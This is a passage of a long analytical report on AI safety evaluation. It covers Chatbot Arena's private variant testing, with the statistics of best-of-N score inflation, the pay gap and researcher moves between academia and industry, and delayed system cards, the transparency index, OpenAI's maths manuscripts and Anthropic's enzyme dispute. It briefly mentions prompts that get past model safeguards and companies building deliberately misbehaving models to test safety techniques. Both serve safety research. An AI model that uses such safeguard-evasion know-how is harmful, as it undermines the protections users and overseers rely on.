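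Outsiders can reanalyse the tables that Anthropic released with the index and test OpenAI's classification method on public conversations, as OpenAI's team did when it compared its classifiers with human judgments on *WildChat*. But they can't draw their own sample, check that the classifiers work equally well on private conversations, or count something the company chose not to count. The privacy protections also hide some of what a safety researcher would most want to see. For example, Clio drops small groups, which would include a handful of people planning an attack.

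### A public ranking and its private tests

Rankings are supposed to give outsiders a measure of models that doesn't depend on the developers' own tests. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, began as a university project in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that model i beats model j as

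P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)),

where β is a model's strength. Arena then converts β to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

Singh and colleagues examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the team worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. To find privately tested models, they collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories. A company could see the scores of all its private variants and publish only one. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer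 with 27 variants made one model public, and it ranked second.

Meta should also have made clear that its entry was a version customised to please voters, Arena complained in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. The ordinary version did much worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

Large developers also received more of Arena's user data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they got 62.8%, or 68 times as much as the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley combined. Companies that entered more variants collected more prompts, and Arena showed some companies' models far more often. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka.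 A developer that hosted its own model saw every prompt sent to it, while one whose model ran elsewhere could request only 20% of the data.

To test whether the data were useful, the team fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with another language model as judge. The copies beat a Meta model of similar size 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data improved their performance on Arena's prompts without making them better in general.

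LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that it had helped Cohere test nine models before release, and that the site showed the best models more often to improve the experience for users. It pointed out that ArenaHard involves no human votes. It also put open models' share of the data at 40.9% and accused Singh and colleagues of counting only 8.8%. The two sides barely disagree about this share, because the 8.8% leaves out models that have open weights but are not fully open-source. Singh and colleagues estimated the share at 29.7% for those models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6%.

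The main dispute is over how much a developer gains by testing many variants. Singh and colleagues estimate the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replied that these figures came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between variants, and that its own analysis gave a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

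Suppose a developer enters N identical copies of a model and publishes the highest score. Each copy's score is the model's true strength plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Each score had a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, so σ is about 10. The table uses the standard result for the expected maximum of N normally distributed errors.

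| Copies tested | Expected error of the best score | If σ = 10 | If σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 22 points | 11 points |

The calculation gives LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 copies if σ is 5, which would require about four times as many votes per copy as a σ of 10. So LMArena is right that luck alone would not add 100 points. But 20 points can still matter, since four other models ranked between Cohere's two identical copies. LMArena is also right that new votes dilute the error. If a score was 20 points too high after 1,000 votes before release, 3,000 new votes would reduce the excess to about five points.

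Real variants differ, so a developer that picks the best of 27 also gains some real quality, at least as Arena's voters judge it. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Willison thought Arena's first replies avoided the central complaint that companies could quietly withdraw low scores.

The top score in a ranking can be too high even when nobody tests in private, because the leader of a crowded field has usually had some luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew smaller random samples of the tasks, ranked the 173 entries on each sample and measured how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for sample size, they concluded that the top score of 79.2% was about 0.9 percentage points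 too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that.

Xu and colleagues could make this correction because they had every entry's results. Nobody can do the same for a developer's private tests without knowing how many there were. Safety scores can be biased for the same reason that the best of ten Arena scores is too high. If a company measures how often ten versions of a model give dangerous answers and reports the lowest rate, that rate will tend to be too low.

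Arena has changed some of its rules since the dispute. In September 2025, it still showed higher-scoring models more often (LMArena, 2025). Its April 2026 policy describes models' chances of being shown as "typically uniform", with adjustments for new and leading models (Arena, 2026). Scores from pre-release tests now count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies can still test several variants and receive the results privately, along with users' conversations. In January 2026, Arena announced that it was selling evaluations to AI laboratories and working with OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which it ranks (LMArena, 2026). Some of the companies it ranks are therefore potential customers, which gives Arena a reason to keep them happy but doesn't show that the ranking favours them.

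### Why companies keep data private, and what they could share

Privacy is the best reason for withholding users' conversations from academics. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and deleting names does little good if the story identifies the writer. But this reason doesn't apply to other data, such as how many variants a company tested or how often its safeguards triggered last month.

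For such counts, Strauss and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Under a strict setting (ε = 0.1, with at most one event per person), the noise in a count has a standard deviation of about 14. This makes no practical difference to a count of 10,000 but can obscure a count of five, so rare harms need another method.

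One option is a secure research environment, where researchers analyze the company's data and take away only approved results. OpenAI's usage study, co-written by a Harvard economist, matched ChatGPT use with employment data this way. The technique evidently works, but OpenAI chose the partners and the subject. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships often require the company's approval before publication, which makes them poorly suited to studying whether the company's product is harmful.

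Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to withhold some data than other data. Besiroglu and colleagues note that companies may hold back models, code and data to stop competitors from learning from them. Competitors could use a list of everything in a training set, but they would learn very little from the number of times a company ran a safety test. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should remain confidential, and propose showing the most sensitive ones to a few auditors on company premises under a non-disclosure agreement. Companies already make such arrangements with financial auditors and potential buyers. Access of this kind would help auditors check a company's claims, but it would be less useful for research because other academics could not repeat the work.

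The risk of lawsuits is a harder obstacle to overcome. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers by early 2025, and letting researchers search training data may give future plaintiffs evidence. Logs could also become evidence of bias or manipulation. Controlled inspection is possible, since lawyers for *The New York Times* have searched OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided, but they got that access only through a lawsuit. Researchers usually depend on the company's consent, although they have some rights in Europe to data from large online platforms.

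Strauss and colleagues would give verified academics limited samples, accredited auditors deeper access and regulators the power to demand the rest. They compare this to American banking, where banks must report suspicious transactions and the law protects them from lawsuits over reports made in good faith. The comparison works better for regulators than for academics, because banks file these reports confidentially and may not reveal that one exists. The proposal also needs a safe harbour, or legal protection for companies that share data and for researchers who study them. If that protection is too broad, people harmed by an AI system could find it harder to sue. Brundage and colleagues would therefore limit it to good-faith work that follows established practice.

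## How do careers, pay and funding shape what each side studies?

More computing power and data would help safety evaluation only if researchers had good reasons to work on it. A PhD student who spends a year checking a developer's safety claim may have nothing to publish if the claim holds. An employee of the developer who finds that the claim is false may not be free to tell anyone outside the company.

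### What each side rewards

Universities hire and promote people mainly for papers, citations and grants, and paper reviewers tend to prefer new ideas. Companies reward work that improves products, raises revenue, creates intellectual property or helps their reputation.

The two systems overlap early in a career, because companies use conference papers to decide whom to hire. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) measured this at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. The study followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, and compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar careers and reviewer ratings. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about three percentage points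 after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Among students, acceptance helped men get jobs at those companies and women get tenure-track university posts.

A student who hopes to work at Google therefore has much the same reason as a future professor to write papers that conference reviewers like. The table shows how these incentives probably affect five kinds of safety work, based on reasoning rather than measurement.

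| Safety work | Reward in a university | Reward in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a new way around a model's safeguards | High, because it is new | High if it leads to a fix |
| Repeating another team's test | Low | Low, except for routine tests of its own models |
| Running a test that finds no problem | Low, because it is hard to publish | High, because it supports a release |
| Monitoring one harm for many years | Low, because it outlasts most grants and PhDs | Depends on whether customers care |
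| Finding a fault that embarrasses a developer | High, unless the developer pays for the work | High for fixing it, low for publishing it |

Academics struggle to publish tests that find no problem, while a developer can put them in a system card. This difference could distort what the public reads. Even if both sides ran the same tests and got the same results, universities' published results would show more failures than companies' would. Replication would help to settle the resulting disagreements, but neither side gains much from doing it.

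### Who leaves universities, and for how much

The best figures on pay come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It matches academic authors to US Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings, and follows 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The job records matter because people who leave universities often stop publishing, so studies that rely only on papers lose track of them.

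The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" covers every employer outside higher education, so a professor who moves to a hospital counts as moving to industry. The number at universities also grew, from about 3,800 around 2000 to 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry grew from 3,500 to 22,500. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%.

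The pay figures below are the earnings needed to reach the top 1% or top 10% of AI researchers in each sector, in 2015 dollars.

| | Industry, 2001 | Industry, 2021 | Universities, 2001 | Universities, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 | $183,500 | $185,700 |

At the top 1%, the pay gap between industry and universities grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million. Few researchers will earn that much, so the gap at the top 10%, which grew from about $53,000 to $332,000, better reflects the choice a successful academic faces. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation, though Akcigit and colleagues attribute this partly to a growing number of PhD students and part-time teachers in the data.

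These figures exclude unexercised stock options and later gains on shares, and they end before the hiring race that followed ChatGPT. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026). Trading firms also compete for researchers. They typically pay new PhDs in machine learning and related fields $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year, according to one recruiter cited in The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*.

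As pay rose, the share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year went from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it reached 6.6% in 2021, about six times the rate for older colleagues. After 2017, young researchers moved more often to firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees, while moves to other employers stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues link this to the transformer, which suited companies with a lot of data and compute. But Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of the increase may only reflect Google reaching the age cutoff.

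Evidence from 2026 is less systematic. A rough count by *The Atlantic* found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ifanr. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply this year and that he expected most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, according to Zhang's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which recounts reporting by The Information. Gonzalez said access to industry's research resources was one reason not to return.

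Some people who leave universities go into safety work. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported that Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician, announced he was joining OpenAI's safety division just minutes after he won his field's most prestigious award. His move means more people work on safety, but fewer can do so independently.

### What leavers stop publishing

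People who change jobs differ from people who stay put, so comparing leavers with everyone else would be misleading. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved into industry with academics who moved from one university post to another, matching them by field, age and year. Their method, difference-in-differences, works like this:

effect = (change in output among those who left) − (change in output among those who switched university posts).

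Three years after moving, researchers who left academia for industry between 2004 and 2018 were publishing 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison and producing 530% more patents. Their earnings were 63% higher.

The 530% rise in patents is small in absolute terms. Before moving, the leavers averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year, so the rise amounts to about 0.3 more patents a year, or one every three years. The 65% fall in papers amounts to about 1.4 fewer a year. The patent estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 120% to 1,700%, compared with 57% to 71% for the fall in papers. The extra patents made up for only a small part of the missing papers, and anyone outside the company would find it hard to see where the rest of the leavers' effort went.

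Moving to a company probably causes much of the fall in publishing. The comparison removes fixed differences between people, and the two groups' output followed similar trends before the move. The fall also grew over time, from 25% in the year of the move to 49% a year later and 65% after three years, as it would if people were finishing papers they had begun at university. But 65% is not a precise measure of the effect of moving, because people chose their jobs. Someone who was tired of publishing may have chosen a company for that reason, and would probably have published less anyway. The academics who switched universities had been publishing more to begin with, at 3.39 papers a year. The study included only leavers who stayed in industry, so the estimate leaves out people who came back after a year or two.

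Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall in a different dataset, covering 150,000 computer scientists worldwide. Five years after joining one of the six large companies, researchers published about 57% less than those who had taken tenure-track posts, and 46% less on AI. By a rough calculation, this means about 1,050 fewer public AI papers a year. The researchers who joined companies had been increasing their output especially quickly before they moved. They may have done so to attract an offer, in which case the estimate is too high.

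After joining the companies, the same researchers published a larger number of highly cited AI papers, but fewer in other parts of computer science. The loss therefore falls more on ordinary AI papers than on influential ones. This is still a concern for safety evaluation, because replications and long-term monitoring are seldom highly cited.

### Where new PhDs go

In 2011, 40.9% of new AI PhDs went to industry and 41.6% to academia, according to AI Index figures cited by ifanr. By 2022, the shares were 70.7% and 20%. The shift appears smaller in data from Miserocchi and colleagues, which cover all of computer science. The share of PhD graduates working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020.

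The trend may now have turned. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and that all of the growth went to academia. It also reports that the share going to industry stayed flat, which seems inconsistent. If, for example, 71 of 100 graduates joined companies in 2022 and academia took all 22 extra graduates in 2024, industry's share would have fallen from 71% to about 58%. The two statements would be consistent if the number joining industry, rather than the share, stayed flat.

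Researchers who start at a university do not necessarily stay. If young academics kept leaving at the 2021 rate of 6.6% a year, nearly three in ten would be gone within five years.

### Company money inside universities

Researchers can have a financial interest in a company without leaving their university. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers had a second job outside higher education in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. The share was slightly higher among university employees in general (12.8%), but second jobs provided only 3.7% of their earnings, compared with 7.6% for AI researchers. The true figures are probably higher, because the records miss most consulting fees.

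Companies also give money to universities directly, sometimes while hiring their staff. Google donated $600,000 to Geoffrey Hinton's research group at Toronto just before it announced in 2013 that it was buying his company, according to *연봉 격차 넘어 GPU·데이터까지… 최전선 AI 연구도 기업 중심으로* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Google DeepMind gave Oxford millions of dollars in research funding when it hired seven researchers from two start-ups with roots there. Three of the seven were professors who kept joint posts at the university.

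In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and Meredith Whittaker argued that academics who depend on the companies' computers and data are in a weak position to criticise them. They identified a conflict of interest but did not measure whether company money makes researchers' results more favourable to the company.

The evidence about which subjects people study is better. Studies reviewed in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) found that AI research, especially by companies alone or with universities, was concentrating on fewer tasks and methods. This could happen without any pressure on academics, since a company may fund people who already work on what it needs. Either way, fewer people would study safety evaluation questions that no company wants to pay for.

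Some company-backed work reports unwelcome results. Anthropic helped to run the study of malicious documents in training data, but the finding applied to every developer and did not harm Anthropic in particular. Cohere employees worked on the critical study of Chatbot Arena, but Cohere competed with the companies that the study described as favoured. A fairer test of influence would compare what funded and unfunded teams report about the same model after committing to a method in advance.

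The source of the money matters as well as the amount. G-Research, a London trading firm, funds 43 PhD students at eight British universities and says it does not expect them to join the firm or work on finance, according to The Business Times. It hopes to become better known among potential recruits. Students funded this way have no obvious reason to soften their criticism of OpenAI or Google.

### How companies limit their own researchers

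Researchers who join a company for its computing power may still have to wait for it. Google rations its chips among paying customers, its search business and its own AI laboratory, according to *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. In 2025 Andrew Dai, then a Google researcher, noticed that the company's Gemini model could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to work on the problem, so he left and founded a company to do it.

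Google Brain, which merged with another Google laboratory in 2023, used to give each researcher credits to spend in an internal market for chips, and some people borrowed credits from colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Google still sets aside some compute for individual projects, but Dai said that less is available whenever the company trains a large model. In 2024 one training run led Google to pause some research for about three months, and some people abandoned their projects. Researchers who want more compute now often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next Gemini.

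Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at a start-up that studies the inner workings of models, said that some people at leading laboratories work on language models even when they are more interested in something else. He said that people who work on other things may get no chips. Google replied that it directs compute to its most important priorities and balances customers' needs against long-term research.

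Most of these critics now run or work for start-ups, so they have a reason to say that work is better there. None of their examples involved a safety test. Still, a safety project that won't improve the next model would have to compete for the same chips unless managers reserved some for it.

In late 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing negative results from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs AI might replace (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). Tom Cunningham, who had co-written OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, left that September. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). He now works at METR. At least one other member of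 the team also left.

This account depends heavily on unnamed sources and on one employee's side of a disagreement. The ChatGPT study shows that the team could publish substantial work, but it does not refute the complaint, because a company can publish accurate studies and still mislead readers by withholding unfavourable ones.

Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors between May and July 2026 to study AI's effect on jobs, and Tiku reported concern that corporate backing could distort such research. The dean of Stanford's business school worries about losing faculty to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

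### The case for company safety teams

Despite these limits, a company's own staff may be best placed to find faults in its models. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum post about jobs at leading AI companies, cites their access to frontier models, compute and the engineering systems needed to work with them. Staff can build deliberately misbehaving models to see whether a safety technique catches them, or test whether the protections around a new model work. ifanr reported that Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind because frontier safety research needed data, compute and a budget.

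Companies also have commercial reasons to look for faults. A model that deletes a customer's files will lose that customer, and a serious accident could bring lawsuits or new laws. How far this motive reaches depends on who suffers. Suppose a fault has probability p of causing harm worth H, finding and fixing it costs c, and the company would bear a share s of the harm. A company that considers only its own losses will pay for the work if

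s × p × H > c.

If safety work costs $500,000 and would prevent a 1% chance of $200 million in harm, it avoids an expected $2 million in harm and is worth doing for society as a whole. A company that would bear all the harm would pay for the work, but one that would bear only a tenth expects to lose $200,000 and would not. On this reasoning, companies should be good at finding faults that hurt their customers and worse at finding harms to other people, such as fraud victims. Slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, may get little attention even though customers suffer them, because the damage is hard to trace back to the company.

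Reputation and staff beliefs can make a company do more than this. A venture capitalist writing for Brookings argues that AI researchers have unusual power over their employers because they are so hard to replace. Researchers have opposed military contracts, written open letters and asked the US financial regulator to investigate their own company. If so, high pay may strengthen safety research inside companies, because the scarcity that raises salaries also makes managers reluctant to lose anyone.

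Other writers think that safety staff can't outweigh the effects of a company's main business. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, another forum post, argues that nobody should work at a frontier laboratory, because its main product is research that makes models more capable. Good equipment also helps less when testers have little time to use it. OpenAI gave staff nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch, according to sources cited by Fortune (2024).

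Frazier (2026), writing with the economist Bharat Chandar, argues for staying outside the AI companies in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*. Company employees use models that are months ahead of anything the public has, and Frazier and Chandar warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. Staff who disagree with their employer can resign, and many have. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working there on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August 2024. Those who leave can speak more freely, but they lose the access to unreleased models that made them useful as testers.

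## What do companies publish, and when?

Employees of an AI developer can usually publish only what the company approves. Outsiders therefore learn about most company tests from documents that the company writes and releases when it chooses. Academics can decide what to post online, but they need reviewers' approval to publish it in a conference or journal.

### Two routes from result to reader

A university group with a new result usually starts by posting a preprint, a complete paper that no reviewer has read. The website that hosts it screens out spam and obvious nonsense but doesn't look for errors. The group also submits the paper to a conference or journal, whose editors send it to a few unpaid experts. These reviewers check the reasoning and ask for changes but seldom rerun experiments. The group revises the paper, and the editors accept or reject it. After a rejection, the group submits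 it elsewhere.

At a company, managers, lawyers or communications staff first review the result and can ask for changes or stop publication. The company then releases a blog post, a system card or a preprint, often on the day it launches a product. It may have invited outside evaluators to test the model, but no editor can reject the document. Companies also submit many papers to conferences, where the same reviewers assess them as other submissions, but they don't normally submit system cards.

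| | University paper | System card or company post |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks it first | Nobody for a preprint, a few reviewers for the final version | The company's staff, sometimes with invited evaluators |
| What the authors must disclose | Methods, funding and conflicts of interest, under the publisher's rules | Whatever the law requires or the company has promised |
| What sets the date | Conference deadlines and the speed of reviewers | Usually a product launch |
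| How authors correct errors | A new version, a published correction or a retraction | An edited page, with or without a notice |

Companies now announce some of their results on social media, but they have no convention of leaving a mistaken post online with a notice that explains the problem, as journals normally do with retracted papers. In 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts, according to a press story reposted on SoylentNews.

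### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish, as The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts. It was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer, so Google has a commercial reason to be more careful.

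The six-month delay may do little harm to safety evaluation, since most of the papers it covers are probably about how to build models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also reports a more worrying claim from researchers, that DeepMind held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. The complaint resembles the one about OpenAI's economic research. Both rely on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't count papers that were never published.

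### Models released before their safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its version of a system card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card three weeks after first offering the model to the public as a "preview". In August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused Google of a breach of trust, citing its promise at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks.

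OpenAI published its system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after launch. It never issued one for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. Developers had also promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. A preview that anyone can use carries much the same risks as a full release, so it is a weak defence of Google to argue, as some people do, that this promise set no deadline. For three weeks, outsiders could test Google's model but had no company results to compare with their own.

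### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. It doesn't measure safety, so a company could earn points by publishing a poor test result. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition, covered ten developers and 13 areas, including training data, compute, capabilities and risks. On average, developers got 62% of the available points for disclosing capabilities, but only 26% for risk mitigations, 24% for risks, 20% for data and 17% for compute.

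*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but some of this fall may come from changes in the index. The team designed the 2025 indicators that year, so the two averages are not based on the same set. It invited 23 companies to report on themselves. Only seven did, and the team wrote reports on six others itself. A company that doesn't take part will probably score lower, because the team has less information about it.

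IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, so the new indicators didn't make a high score impossible. The other 12 companies averaged about 36. The evidence that most companies disclose little is therefore stronger than the evidence that they disclose much less than they did a year earlier.

### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

OpenAI became more open about its mathematical results during 2026. That summer it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of proofs by an unreleased model, and said that each proof had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

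On 6 October OpenAI published another 722 manuscripts. This time it also disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results, or about one family for every 11 problems. This ratio isn't quite a success rate, because a family can contain several results and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

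Mathematicians can check the proofs without trusting OpenAI. About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Lean can't determine whether a result is new or important, and a person still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean matches the one in the manuscript.

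The remaining proofs need human readers. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, OpenAI handled the errors much as a good journal would, attaching a note to each withdrawn manuscript and promising to keep earlier versions public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

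Outsiders know much less about how the model produced the proofs. OpenAI hasn't named the model, and it released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. Scientific American reported that OpenAI hadn't published the prompts, although *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line telling the model to solve each problem even if it was "open". Several mathematicians told the magazine that some questions were so specific that the model had probably come up with them itself. OpenAI didn't respond on that point. Without access to the model, nobody else can repeat the exercise to see how much human help it needed.

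A week before the release, a panel of mathematicians urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such results, and to avoid using them as marketing. OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice, but it followed only part of it. Most reports call the panel independent, though Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that OpenAI formed it.

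Publishing so many manuscripts at once also left much of the checking to people who hadn't volunteered for it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified ones first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wanted it to also publish the problems the model had failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands.

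Safety results are harder to check than these proofs. A skilled reader can verify a proof even if its author is secretive, because the proof contains the evidence for its conclusion. To check a claim that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests, a reader needs the requests, the answers, the grading rules and the model.

### The enzyme dispute

Two weeks before the mathematics release, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery of an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One copy found a row of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for such an enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the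 new system does.

Anthropic used the same post to introduce its new biology laboratory. Chief executive Dario Amodei mentioned the finding to the UN Security Council on the day the post appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The supporting paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, lists only Anthropic as its authors' employer. It appeared on bioRxiv, the main preprint site for biology, on 11 October, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). No outside reviewer had approved the paper before news outlets reported the finding.

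Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the system for four years and had shared its work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He said he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work, and thought it more likely that existing knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than Anthropic's talk of autonomous discovery suggested.

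NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic has said it didn't train the model on users' conversations, and that there is no established evidence that it used Mestre's work. A Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, so several groups may have been working close to the same discovery.

Other laboratories can look for the repeats in viral DNA and redo Anthropic's experiments, which found short RNA copies of the repeats in infected bacteria. But they can't check the claim that Claude made the discovery with little human direction. Yoon and colleagues support that claim with transcripts of Claude's sessions and signals from inside Mythos 5, a model whose weights Anthropic keeps private. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. They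 knew which kind of enzyme was worth searching for, though that doesn't show that they steered the search.

Mestre's claim is also difficult to assess because his group hadn't published its work. Academics often keep findings to themselves until a paper is ready, since most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. Within months of forming its biology group, Anthropic had released more for outsiders to examine than Mestre's group had in four years of work.

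### Reasons for delay and secrecy

Security is a good reason to delay publication briefly. If a tester finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, publishing it at once would help attackers, while waiting gives the developer time to fix the problem. That delay can end once the problem is fixed, but a delay for competitive reasons could continue indefinitely, because a company can always benefit from keeping a useful method secret. Safety results seldom reveal such methods, though.

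Some details are hazardous no matter when they are published. Anthropic reported that Claude had designed working protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* described the results as "dual-use", meaning they could be used to help or to harm. In such cases, a company has good reason to leave out the laboratory steps, but less reason to hide that a model has become dangerous. Transformer argues that biosecurity experts and officials need to hear about such abilities immediately so they can prepare defences.

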